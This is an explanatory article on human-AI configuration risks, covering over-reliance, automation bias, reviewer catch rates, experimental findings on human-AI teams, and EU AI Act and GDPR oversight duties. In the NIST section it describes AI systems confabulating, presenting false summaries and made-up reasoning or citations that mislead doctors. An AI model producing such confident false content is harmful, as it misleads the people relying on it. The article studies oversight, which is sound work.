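# Human-AI configuration risks: how people read AI outputs and where people belong in AI-assisted decisions

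## What human-AI configuration means and how it goes wrong

A human-AI configuration is the arrangement in which a person and an AI system work together. It covers what the system produces, who sees it and when, and who decides. Examples include a doctor reading a scan alongside software that suggests a diagnosis, and a person asking a chatbot about a rash. Human-AI configuration risks are the harms that come from the arrangement itself. The person and the system can still get the answer wrong together, even if the system performs as well as its makers measured and the person is good at the job.

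Suppose an emergency doctor has a patient with chest pain and shortness of breath. Software has analysed the X-ray and shows "pneumonia, 80%", but the patient actually has a blood clot in the lung, which needs quite different treatment. If the doctor accepts the label, prescribes antibiotics and stops looking, this is over-reliance, which means accepting an AI output that is wrong.

The doctor may also misread the software's output, taking 80% as a measure of how severe the illness is when it is the software's estimate of how likely pneumonia is. Even when the software is right, a doctor who makes this mistake could send home a very sick patient whose blurred X-ray produced only 55%. Another risk is under-reliance, which means rejecting or ignoring a correct output. For example, the software flags the next patient, who does have pneumonia, but the doctor dismisses the warning after a week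 of false alarms.

The hospital may also require a doctor to approve every report but show the doctor only the label and not the image, or allow only twenty seconds per case. The doctor then approves reports without enough information or time to judge them. This is probably the hardest failure to notice, because if the software is right nine times in ten, nine in ten approvals will look fine, and every report will be signed whether or not the doctor could have caught an error.

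A fix for one of these failures can be useless or harmful for another. A clearer label helps a doctor who misreads the number, but not one who has only twenty seconds to review it. Telling doctors to distrust the software may reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

### NIST's definition

The term "human-AI configuration" comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that develops measurement methods and technical guidance. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), published in July as NIST AI 600-1, is a "profile", meaning that it applies an older, more general NIST framework to one technology. Here the technology is generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and other content. The profile lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. The seventh is human-AI configuration, which NIST defines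 as "arrangements of or interactions between a human and an AI system" that can lead to any of five outcomes.

A person may inappropriately anthropomorphize the system, treating it as if it had human feelings or intentions. Algorithmic aversion is the tendency to avoid an algorithm's advice even when the algorithm outperforms the alternative. Automation bias is the tendency to defer too much to automated outputs, which can include not looking for what the system missed. The other outcomes are over-reliance, as with the missed clot, and emotional entanglement, where a user becomes attached to the system.

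This list only partly matches the doctor's four failures. Automation bias and algorithm aversion are tendencies in a person, whereas over-reliance and under-reliance are things a person does in a particular case. A doctor with a strong automation bias does no damage on a day when the software makes no mistakes. The list also omits misreading and approval without the means to judge, though NIST gives advice related to both elsewhere in the profile, where it tells organisations to set out who does what in a human-AI configuration and to check whether users understand where AI content came from.

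Section 2.7 of the profile gives the reasoning. People bring expertise in their own field to an AI system but may know little about how such systems work. Experts may therefore avoid generative AI without good reason, and deprive themselves or others of its benefits. People may also come to over-rely on it as it grows more complex and more reliable, or believe without justification that its content is better than content from other sources. NIST treats this as automation bias, and adds that it can worsen other risks on the list, such as biased output and confabulation, its word for false content that a system presents with confidence.

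Users stay alert when a system is wrong half the time, but when it is wrong once in 200 cases, they find nothing in the other 199 checks and may learn to stop checking. If so, better models will not remove over-reliance and may make each remaining error harder to catch. NIST gives no figures for this effect.

A hypothetical in the same profile shows how automation bias and confabulation combine. An AI system produces a false summary of a patient's records, and doctors who believe it make a wrong diagnosis or recommend the wrong treatment. NIST notes that systems may also make up reasoning or citations to support an answer, which makes the answer more convincing to someone trying to check it. The harm occurs only if the summary is false and the doctor believes it, since a doctor who notices the error just loses some time.

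NIST intends both the profile and the framework behind it for voluntary use. To address this risk, the profile suggests that organisations write acceptable-use policies for different configurations, monitor how those configurations turn out, and involve end users in testing that includes crisis scenarios. It also suggests testing human proficiency separately from the AI's capabilities. A model's high score on a medical exam, for example, is no evidence that a nurse can tell when the model is wrong. NIST sets no threshold for how many errors an overseer, a person assigned to check the system's outputs, should catch.

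### Where the idea comes from

The general framework behind the profile is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which a 2020 act of Congress directed NIST to write. Its Appendix C describes human-AI configurations that range from fully autonomous to fully manual. An AI system can make decisions by itself, defer them to a human expert, or provide an additional opinion to a human decision maker. According to NIST, some systems, such as a model that improves video compression, need no human oversight. For the rest, NIST wants organisations to define the human roles clearly and keep them distinct.

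NIST acknowledged in the appendix that little was known about the subject. In some conditions, such as tasks that depend on perception, the AI can amplify human biases, making joint decisions more biased than those of the person or the AI alone. Organisations that account for such variation can instead get complementarity, where the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. NIST called for more study of how far people have the power and the incentive to challenge an AI's output. It also suggested that data on how often and why people overrule deployed systems "may be useful to collect and analyze".

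Most of the thinking behind human-AI configuration predates modern AI and comes from work on cockpits, control rooms and factories. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley divided people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead people to fail to monitor the machine or to make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or under-use of automation. Parasuraman and Riley say false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because designers set the alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the dangerous condition is.

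A hypothetical example shows how strong that effect can be. Suppose an alarm detects 99% of real faults and sounds falsely in 5% of normal checks, and one check in a thousand involves a real fault. In 100,000 checks, the alarm catches 99 of the 100 faults but also sounds in 4,995 of the 99,900 normal checks, so only about one alarm in 51 is real. An operator who starts ignoring this alarm is responding sensibly to experience, but will eventually ignore a real fault.

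Parasuraman and Riley use "abuse" to describe designers and managers automating whatever they can without due regard for human performance, which leaves the operator with whatever tasks remain. They add that abuse can promote misuse and disuse. Of the earlier concepts, this is the closest to the case of the doctor who must approve reports in twenty seconds. Someone decided that the software would read the images and the doctor would sign, without asking what a person could do in between, so it would be wrong to blame the doctor for over-reliance.

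NIST's 2024 generative AI profile still appears to be its current text on human-AI configuration. In June 2026, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page listed the profile with no successor and carried a notice that version 1.0 of the framework was under revision. NIST had also released a concept note that April for a further profile, on critical infrastructure. The framework revision follows a recommendation in the Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* that NIST remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The recommendation does not mention human oversight, so the treatment of configuration may well survive, but NIST has not published the new text.

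The terminology around the framework has since changed. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, uses "Super Intelligence" for what federal law called artificial intelligence. Its framework for bank examiners, OCC (2026), cites Executive Order 14434 as the reason. NIST's topic page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), but after an update on 30 September 2026 it still listed the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name.

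### The basic vocabulary

Writers on oversight usually describe a person's position relative to a "loop" of decisions. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision, so a doctor has to sign an X-ray report before it enters the patient's record. With a human on the loop, the reports go in automatically while a doctor watches and can step in. With the human out of the loop, nobody checks individual outputs, as with video compression. These terms describe the person's position but not what the person can do from it, so a doctor who has twenty seconds to sign a report and can't see the image still counts as in the loop.

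People make two kinds of error with automation. In an error of commission, a person does something wrong because the system prompted it, such as prescribing antibiotics for a blood clot. In an error of omission, a person fails to do something necessary because the system gave no prompt. For example, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground in 1995 after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew didn't intervene as it drifted off course for about a day. Omissions are harder to guard against because a doctor can question a wrong diagnosis on a screen, but has no prompt to look for a tumour that the software didn't mark.

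Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the statement is right. Of 100 statements that a well-calibrated system makes at 80% confidence, about 80 should be right. If only 60 are, the system is overconfident, and if 95 are, it is underconfident. Measuring calibration takes many statements, so one wrong answer at 80% confidence does not show whether a system is well calibrated. Good calibration alone does not make a system useful. If 10% of the patients on a ward have an infection, software that gives every patient a 10% risk is perfectly calibrated but does not help a doctor decide whom to treat.

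An output can be right or wrong, and a person can accept or reject it, which gives four combinations.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Right result | Under-reliance: the person discards a right answer |
| AI is wrong | Over-reliance: the error goes through | The person stops the error, but still has to find the right answer |

Appropriate reliance means telling right outputs from wrong ones and acting accordingly, so that cases fall in the top left and bottom right of the table. A doctor who rejects the software's wrong diagnosis of pneumonia but settles on a pulled muscle still misses the clot. The useful measure of an overseer's vigilance is therefore the catch rate, the share of the AI's errors that the overseer corrects. Its counterpart, the wrong-override rate, is the share of the AI's right outputs that the overseer changes to wrong ones.

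### Why the model's accuracy does not settle the risk

These two rates are enough to show why nobody can read the risk of a configuration off the accuracy of the model inside it. Write *a* for the share of the AI's outputs that are right, *c* for the catch rate and *w* for the wrong-override rate. The share of final decisions that are right is then

*a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The first term counts the right outputs the overseer leaves alone, and the second counts the errors the overseer corrects. Adding the overseer improves on the AI alone only if (1 − *a*)*c* is larger than *aw*.

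In a hypothetical example, X-ray software handles 1,000 cases and gets 900 right. A rested doctor who looks at each image corrects 50 of the 100 errors and wrongly changes 18 of the 900 right answers, so 932 final decisions are right. At the end of a long shift, with a queue waiting, the same doctor corrects only 10 errors and wrongly changes 45 right answers, so 865 are right. The software is 90% accurate both times, but in the second case the hospital would have made fewer errors without the doctor. Experiments have also found real pairings of people and AI that do worse than the AI alone.

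A doctor who improves on a weaker model's results can make a stronger model's results slightly worse. If the software improves to 980 right answers in 1,000 and the rested doctor keeps the same habits, correcting half the errors and changing 2% of the right answers to wrong ones, the doctor now corrects 10 errors and introduces about 20. In practice, the doctor's habits would change as the model improved. The doctor might override it less, which would help, or might look less carefully, as section 2.7 of the profile suggests. The formula also counts all errors equally, although a missed clot is far worse than an unnecessary second scan.

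The two rates depend mostly on factors outside the model. Parasuraman and Riley wrote that the operator's workload, the automation's reliability and consistency, and the prominence of its status indicators influence how well people monitor it. They also found that trust, workload and risk interact, and that individuals differ so widely that predicting who will use automation and when is difficult. NIST writes in the 2023 framework that people perceive and interpret AI output and explanations differently, depending on their preferences, traits and skills. Two hospitals using the same software could have different catch rates if one displays "80%" and the other "likely pneumonia".

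Testing the whole human-AI configuration before use helps, but it has limits. NIST cautions that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in operation. Doctors in a trial know they are being studied, and they probably have more time per case than they will when the wards are full. NIST also notes that a system meant to assist or replace human decisions needs a human baseline for comparison, which is hard to establish because AI systems carry out tasks differently from people. It also warns that people may assume an AI system works well in all settings.

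The OCC, the bank regulator, applies much the same reasoning. Under its framework, examiners may class an AI system's risk by its potential consequences, how much agency the bank has transferred to it and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions could pose a greater risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

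## What adding a person to an AI decision achieves

A hospital may have a doctor review its X-ray software's results before they enter the patient's record for several reasons. The usual one is to reduce wrong diagnoses. The hospital may also want someone who can switch the software off if it suddenly starts reporting every lung as clear, or who will notice that it misses more disease in women than in men. It may want a named person to be accountable for the result. Or it may think that a patient who disputes a diagnosis has a right to put the case to a person.

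Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, distinguish nine such roles. They argue that policymakers often add a person without deciding which role the person will fill, assuming that the combination will be as flexible as a person and as fast and consistent as a machine. It can equally well have the weaknesses of both, with a slow person holding up a fast system and the person's biases undoing its consistency.

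### Different purposes need different arrangements

A doctor who is there for accuracy needs the image, enough time to read it and, ideally, some knowledge that the software lacks. A doctor who is there to stop the software if necessary needs to see when its overall output has changed, and needs permission to stop it without asking anyone first, but may not need to read individual reports.

To check whether a system is fair, somebody has to look at totals by group. An overseer who sees one rejected job applicant can't tell whether the system rejects women more often than equally good men. The person checking also needs a standard of fairness to apply. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) asks whether an employer's overseer must adopt the AI provider's interpretation of fairness. If the overseer's interpretation differs from the provider's, there may be no agreed right answer to use when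 counting the overseer's mistakes.

Adding a person provides accountability only if that person had a real chance to change the result. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns that these set-ups often fail for reasons outside the person's control, and that the law can then make the person a scapegoat. The doctor with twenty seconds per report is clearly at risk of this. A patient's right to a human hearing requires a doctor only in disputed cases, but that doctor must be able to reverse the decision. This right could be worth having even if it didn't improve accuracy, and the law sometimes requires a person for such reasons.

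An example in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) shows how to write down the purpose of oversight before designing it, and how easy it is to leave out a measure the purpose requires. Software scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100. The stated goal is to assess how well applicants fit the job, and the stated risk is that the software rates some people or groups below their actual suitability. The outcomes are time-to-hire and the later job performance of those hired. Neither would reveal the stated risk, because a good applicant whom the software wrongly rejects has no job performance to measure. An employer worried about that risk would have to interview some of the rejected applicants.

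### Two tests of success

Even when accuracy is the only goal, whether adding a person helps depends on the comparison. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) gave physicians a heart-sound AI that gradually failed. They propose that oversight may count as successful if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or if together they do no worse than the person alone.

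The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose a radiologist is right 85% of the time, the software 92%, and the pair 89%. The pair passes the unassisted-person test but fails the AI-alone test. If a faulty update then cuts the software to 60% and the pair to 75%, the pair beats the AI, but patients would be better off with a radiologist who hadn't seen the software's answers. A hospital could call both situations a success by reporting only the comparison that favors the pair.

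The right comparison depends on what the hospital would otherwise do. If it would let the software run unattended, the radiologist and software together have to outperform the software alone to justify the radiologist's time. If it has to keep a radiologist anyway, the comparison is between how well the radiologist performs with the software and without it.

### The break-even rule

Whether a reviewer passes the AI-alone test depends on the catch rate and the wrong-override rate. As the previous section showed, review helps only if

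error rate × catch rate > accuracy × wrong-override rate

or, in the same symbols as before, (1 − *a*)*c* > *aw*. Dividing both sides by *a* gives the highest wrong-override rate that a reviewer can afford:

*w* < *c*(1 − *a*)/*a*

If an AI is right 95% of the time, and a reviewer corrects 40% of its errors but wrongly overrides 4% of its right answers, then in 1,000 cases the reviewer corrects 20 of the 50 errors and spoils 38 of the 950 right answers. That leaves 932 right, or 93.2%, which is worse than no review. To break even, the reviewer could spoil at most 20 right answers, or about 2.1% of them. If the AI were right only 80% of the time, a reviewer who caught the same share of errors would correct 80 and could spoil up to 10% of the right answers before breaking even.

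| AI's accuracy | Errors in 1,000 cases | Errors corrected at a 40% catch rate | Highest wrong-override rate before review does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 80 | 10% |
| 90% | 100 | 40 | 4.4% |
| 95% | 50 | 20 | 2.1% |
| 99% | 10 | 4 | 0.4% |

It is therefore harder for review to improve accuracy when the model is better. At 80% accuracy, review helps only if the catch rate is more than 4 times the wrong-override rate. At 95% it has to be more than 19 times, and at 99% more than 99 times. The possible gain also shrinks, since even a flawless reviewer can add only one percentage point to the accuracy of an AI that is right 99% of the time.

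The reviewer's own accuracy limits both the catch rate and the wrong-override rate. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models a person who forms a view, sees the AI's answer and then decides whether to switch, assuming that the person and the AI make mistakes independently. The person corrects an AI error only if they were right at first and reject the AI's advice, so the catch rate is *p*, their accuracy without the AI, times the share of wrong advice they reject. They spoil a right answer only if they were wrong at first and reject the advice, so the wrong-override rate is (1 − *p*) times the share of right advice they reject.

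Suppose a person is right 70% of the time alone, and rejects 40% of the AI's wrong advice and 10% of its right advice. The person then corrects 28% of the AI's errors (the catch rate) and overturns 3% of its right answers (the wrong-override rate). If the AI is 95% accurate, the pair is right about 93.6% of the time, which is far better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. In practice the catch rate would probably be lower, because cases that mislead the AI, such as a blurred X-ray, are likely to mislead the person too.

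The rule also gives the error rate below which review lowers accuracy, which is *w*/(*c* + *w*), or about 9% for the reviewer who catches 40% and spoils 4%. An organisation that wants to drop review on these grounds has to show that its AI's error rate is below that level. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number of consecutive error-free audits needed to show this with 95% confidence is 3 divided by the break-even rate, or about 33 audits for a rate of 9%. In the paper's own case, the break-even rate was 4.5%, which required about 67 clean audits. It had 140 clean briefs, which put the error rate below 2.1%, though this reading was generous because the briefs came from only 20 sets of source material. The audits must also be much more careful than ordinary review, because a reviewer who misses 60% of errors will pass many wrong outputs as clean.

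### What experiments find about accuracy

When the AI is better than the person, most pairings that researchers have studied do no better than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

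The pairs did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). There was a loss of 0.27 on tasks in which people chose among fixed options and a gain of 0.19 on tasks in which they created something, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but with only 34 results for creation tasks, the researchers couldn't distinguish the gain from zero.

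Whether people or the AI were better at the task made an even larger difference. Where people were better, adding the AI produced a gain of 0.46 over the people alone. Where the AI was better, adding people produced a loss of 0.54. One of the pooled papers shows this pattern in two tasks with the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate in both. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it. If so, human review adds the most accuracy on tasks that people already do well without the AI.

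Results varied widely around the average, and the average loss may have depended on older systems. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall loss or gain when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. One could have hoped that generative AI would turn the loss into a gain, since it can discuss a problem instead of just giving a label.

So far, people working with generative AI still do worse on average than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis in October 2026 for generative AI only, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in those, people with AI fell short of the better performer by 0.35. Leaving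 out outlying experiments reduced this shortfall to 0.20. The confidence intervals of the two analyses overlap, so there is no good evidence that the shortfall has grown. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

The new analysis also found better results when the person and the AI did different parts of a task. That fits the break-even rule, since a person working on a separate part has fewer chances to change the AI's right answers to wrong ones. But the researchers treat the finding as exploratory, because the experiments that split the work may have differed in other ways.

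Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the average is too pessimistic because of how researchers run these experiments. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that a typical participant did about 30 cases in one session, without practice and without ever learning the right answers. Only 10 papers included conditions with such feedback. Results with feedback leaned towards a gain (0.12) and results without it towards a loss (0.17), though neither was clearly different from zero. When the AI explained its answers but participants got no feedback, there was a clear loss (0.31). None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so this evidence is only suggestive. Feedback could plausibly help, because a reviewer who never learns which overrides were mistakes has little chance of making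 fewer of them. Many real reviewers don't get feedback either, so the experiments without it may be more realistic than Berger and colleagues' argument implies.

Adding a person can also improve on the AI's performance alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone. Even the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B raised people's scores by an average of 16 percentage points, compared with 24 for GPT-4o. But both models date from 2024 and left more errors for a person to catch than current models would.

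People and AI can also be more accurate together when neither reviews the other's answers. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses, made by people and by AI models, of over 2,100 written cases. Combining diagnoses from both gave more accurate results than either medical professionals or AI systems alone, because the two tended to make different errors. Doctors who have already seen the AI's answer are less likely to make errors that differ from the AI's.

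### Which errors people correct

A catch rate averages over different kinds of error, which people may treat differently. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise with five answers, each already labelled correct or incorrect, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the work deserved 8 and the proposed mark was too harsh. Others saw only one correct answer, so the work deserved 2 and the mark was too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI grading system, and then asked for the teacher's own mark.

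Teachers corrected harsh marks less when they thought an AI had given them. Their final marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair mark when the harsh mark was labelled as a colleague's and 1.59 when it was labelled as the AI's, a gap of about 14%. After adjusting for the teachers' subject, region and other characteristics, the researchers put the gap at 0.30 points, or 22%. For lenient marks, the label made no detectable difference.

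The remaining error is at least as striking as the effect of the label. The proposed mark was 3 points off. Even with the correct answers counted out for them, teachers still ended up 1.4 to 1.9 points off on average, whoever they were told had done the marking. Much of the apparent deference to AI here is therefore a tendency to defer to any proposed mark.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness made the AI look competent. Their evidence for this is weaker, because teachers rated the grader only after marking the work, and rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions. Each teacher also marked only one exercise, and the experiment used no actual AI. But if the pattern holds in schools, students marked down by a harsh AI would recover fewer of their lost marks than students marked down by an equally harsh teacher.

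### Whether overseers prevent discrimination

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a large experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether overseers stop a biased system from discriminating. The researchers first had 528 people do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money, then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality among other personal details, and strongly favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" models used neither.

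In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of candidates. Some had no AI, some had a fair AI and some had a generic one. The researchers told them which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made little difference, and the professionals followed both kinds of AI equally. Without AI, they had favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. Their own preferences influenced their choices just as much with AI as without it, so their decisions as overseers reflected both the AI's bias and their own.

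They did this while following the AI only loosely. Even when it rated one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They therefore probably made the decisions less biased than if the generic AI had chosen alone, which would count as a limited success by the AI-alone test. EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

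One limit is that the professionals earned more if the people they picked performed well but earned nothing extra for choosing fairly, though real recruiters often face similar incentives. In follow-up interviews, participants saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Changing what the model used reduced gender bias more than asking a person to watch for it. An employer who wants human oversight to help would also have to check the overseers' overrides for bias.

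### Rare, severe and unfamiliar cases

Defenders of review can reply that average accuracy is the wrong measure. The doctor may be there for the one patient in a thousand whose condition is new to the software, and a doctor who makes mistakes on a few easy cases may still be worth having. Crootof and colleagues argue that unusual cases are especially hard for algorithms because training data contain few of them, whereas a driver who has never seen a kangaroo will still steer around one at night. They were writing about the systems of 2023, and current models handle many more unusual cases.

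The break-even rule can take severity into account. The reviewer who lowered accuracy from 95% to 93.2% corrected 20 errors and introduced 38. Patients are still better off if the average corrected error would have done more than 1.9 times as much harm as the average introduced one. That ratio is easy to believe for a doctor who catches missed blood clots but orders some unnecessary scans. However, the calculation only works if the reviewer catches the severe errors, and a reviewer who corrects typing mistakes but misses clots could have the same 40% catch rate.

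There is too little evidence to support the argument that people can correct an AI's mistakes in unfamiliar cases. *Confirmation bias* describes experiments by Liu and colleagues in 2021 on three difficult tasks, using cases unlike those the AI had learned from. People should have the most to add in such cases, but the human-AI teams did no better than the AI alone. Three tasks can't settle whether this holds in medicine or aviation, where specialists may know more about their task than the people in such experiments do.

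Better evidence would come from experiments that compare the AI alone, the person alone and the pair, and that score each mistake by the harm it would do. These experiments would need many rare failures. If a dangerous error occurs once in 10,000 cases, a researcher would have to follow about a million cases to see 100. Planting known errors among real cases requires far fewer cases, but *Counting the Bandages* cautions that planted errors can make detection look better than it is. Hospitals and banks could supply the missing data by recording every override and what happened afterwards, which NIST suggested in 2023. Where the person's role is to stop a failing system, studies should measure how long that takes and whether an automatic monitor would have stopped it sooner.

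## What the law requires of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 will soon require organisations to assign people to oversee "high-risk" AI systems, whether or not those people make the decisions more accurate. A system can be high-risk because of its use, for example in hiring, credit scoring or policing, or because it is part of a product that EU law already regulates for safety, such as a medical device. The Act splits responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. For X-ray software, the provider is the software company and the deployer is the hospital.

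### What the provider must build in

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* web page, the overseer must be able to:

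- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or override or reverse its output
- stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The duty on interpretation covers cases such as a doctor misreading "pneumonia, 80%" as a measure of the illness's severity. The safe-state condition matters for devices such as insulin pumps, where cutting the power could harm the patient.

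Article 14 applies these requirements only "as appropriate and proportionate", and it sets no minimum for the share of errors a person must catch or the time they must spend on each case. It also doesn't specify whether a person must approve each decision or may monitor the system and intervene. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), usually recommends approval of each decision for high-risk uses, because the harm may be irreversible. Its guide is not binding, and a hospital could formally follow this advice while giving a doctor only twenty seconds to approve each report.

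A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, for example when a stadium's cameras match a visitor's face to a list of banned fans. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 30% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 9%. If the second checker sees the first one's answer and always agrees, both will confirm 30%. Even checkers who work separately will probably share some mistakes, because they are looking at the same image.

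The two-person rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match could therefore lead to arrest or deportation without a second person having checked it.

### What the deployer must do

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The European Commission's *Article 26* page does not define support, but it probably includes enough time to look at the image. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them.

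The Act's general duty on staff training is now weaker. It used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy". Since July 2026, the amended Article 4 has only required them to take measures to support it, and they need not guarantee any specific level in any individual (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The amendment did not change Article 26, so a hospital still can't assign an untrained doctor to oversee a high-risk system.

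### When the duties start

Nobody has to comply with Articles 14 and 26 yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Hiring software falls under the earlier date and X-ray software probably under the later one. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) attribute the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up the national bodies that are to check compliance.

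Some systems may be exempt for much longer. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems in the first group that are on the market before 2 December 2027 must meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. An employer could buy hiring software in November 2027 and use it for years without Article 14 applying to it. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if no one modifies the systems.

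The Omnibus left the wording of Article 14 unchanged but allows the European Commission to limit how the article applies to some products where other EU safety law gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify which products qualify. It cannot limit Article 26 in this way.

### Automated decisions and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to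 intervene.

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank might try to avoid it by having a clerk click "approve" under each automated refusal. Palmiotto (2024) argues in *When Is a Decision Automated?* that legal definitions of automated decisions fit badly with real systems, many of which assist officials rather than replace them.

The EU Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored people on how likely they were to repay. A bank refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed only its general method and argued that its customers made the decisions. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could have been left without an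 explanation, because SCHUFA would not have counted as making a decision and the bank couldn't explain the score.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier conclude that complying with the AI Act does not ensure compliance with the GDPR. A bank could give its loan officers training, warnings about automation bias and full power to override the score. If they still refuse nearly everyone with a low score, the score may count as the decision. The court gave no percentage at which reliance counts as strong, so a bank can't be sure whether its officers' reliance qualifies.

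### What makes human involvement meaningful

European regulators agree that human oversight requires more than a signature. The European Data Protection Board wants the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the outcome, according to DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026). In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) suggests looking at the reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence.

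The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, sets a higher standard. Its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (TechDispatch #2/2025) defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the decisions. By this definition, a diligent and independent doctor who introduces more errors than they correct would not provide meaningful oversight. The paper explicitly offers no legal interpretation, so a court would not have to adopt this definition.

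The EDPS takes four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. The overseer needs a way to intervene, the information to judge the system's output, real freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm in Poland's job centres sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, which formally met the first condition, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear rules on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

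The fourth condition was not met in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019. The system compared tax data with the earnings welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices when the two didn't match. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but managers set volume targets, and many staff processed notices without proper review. More training would not have solved this, because staff were doing what their managers rewarded.

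The EDPS also proposes that when staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume the decisions are automated and apply oversight accordingly. This is close to the reasoning in SCHUFA, but the organisation would act before anyone sues.

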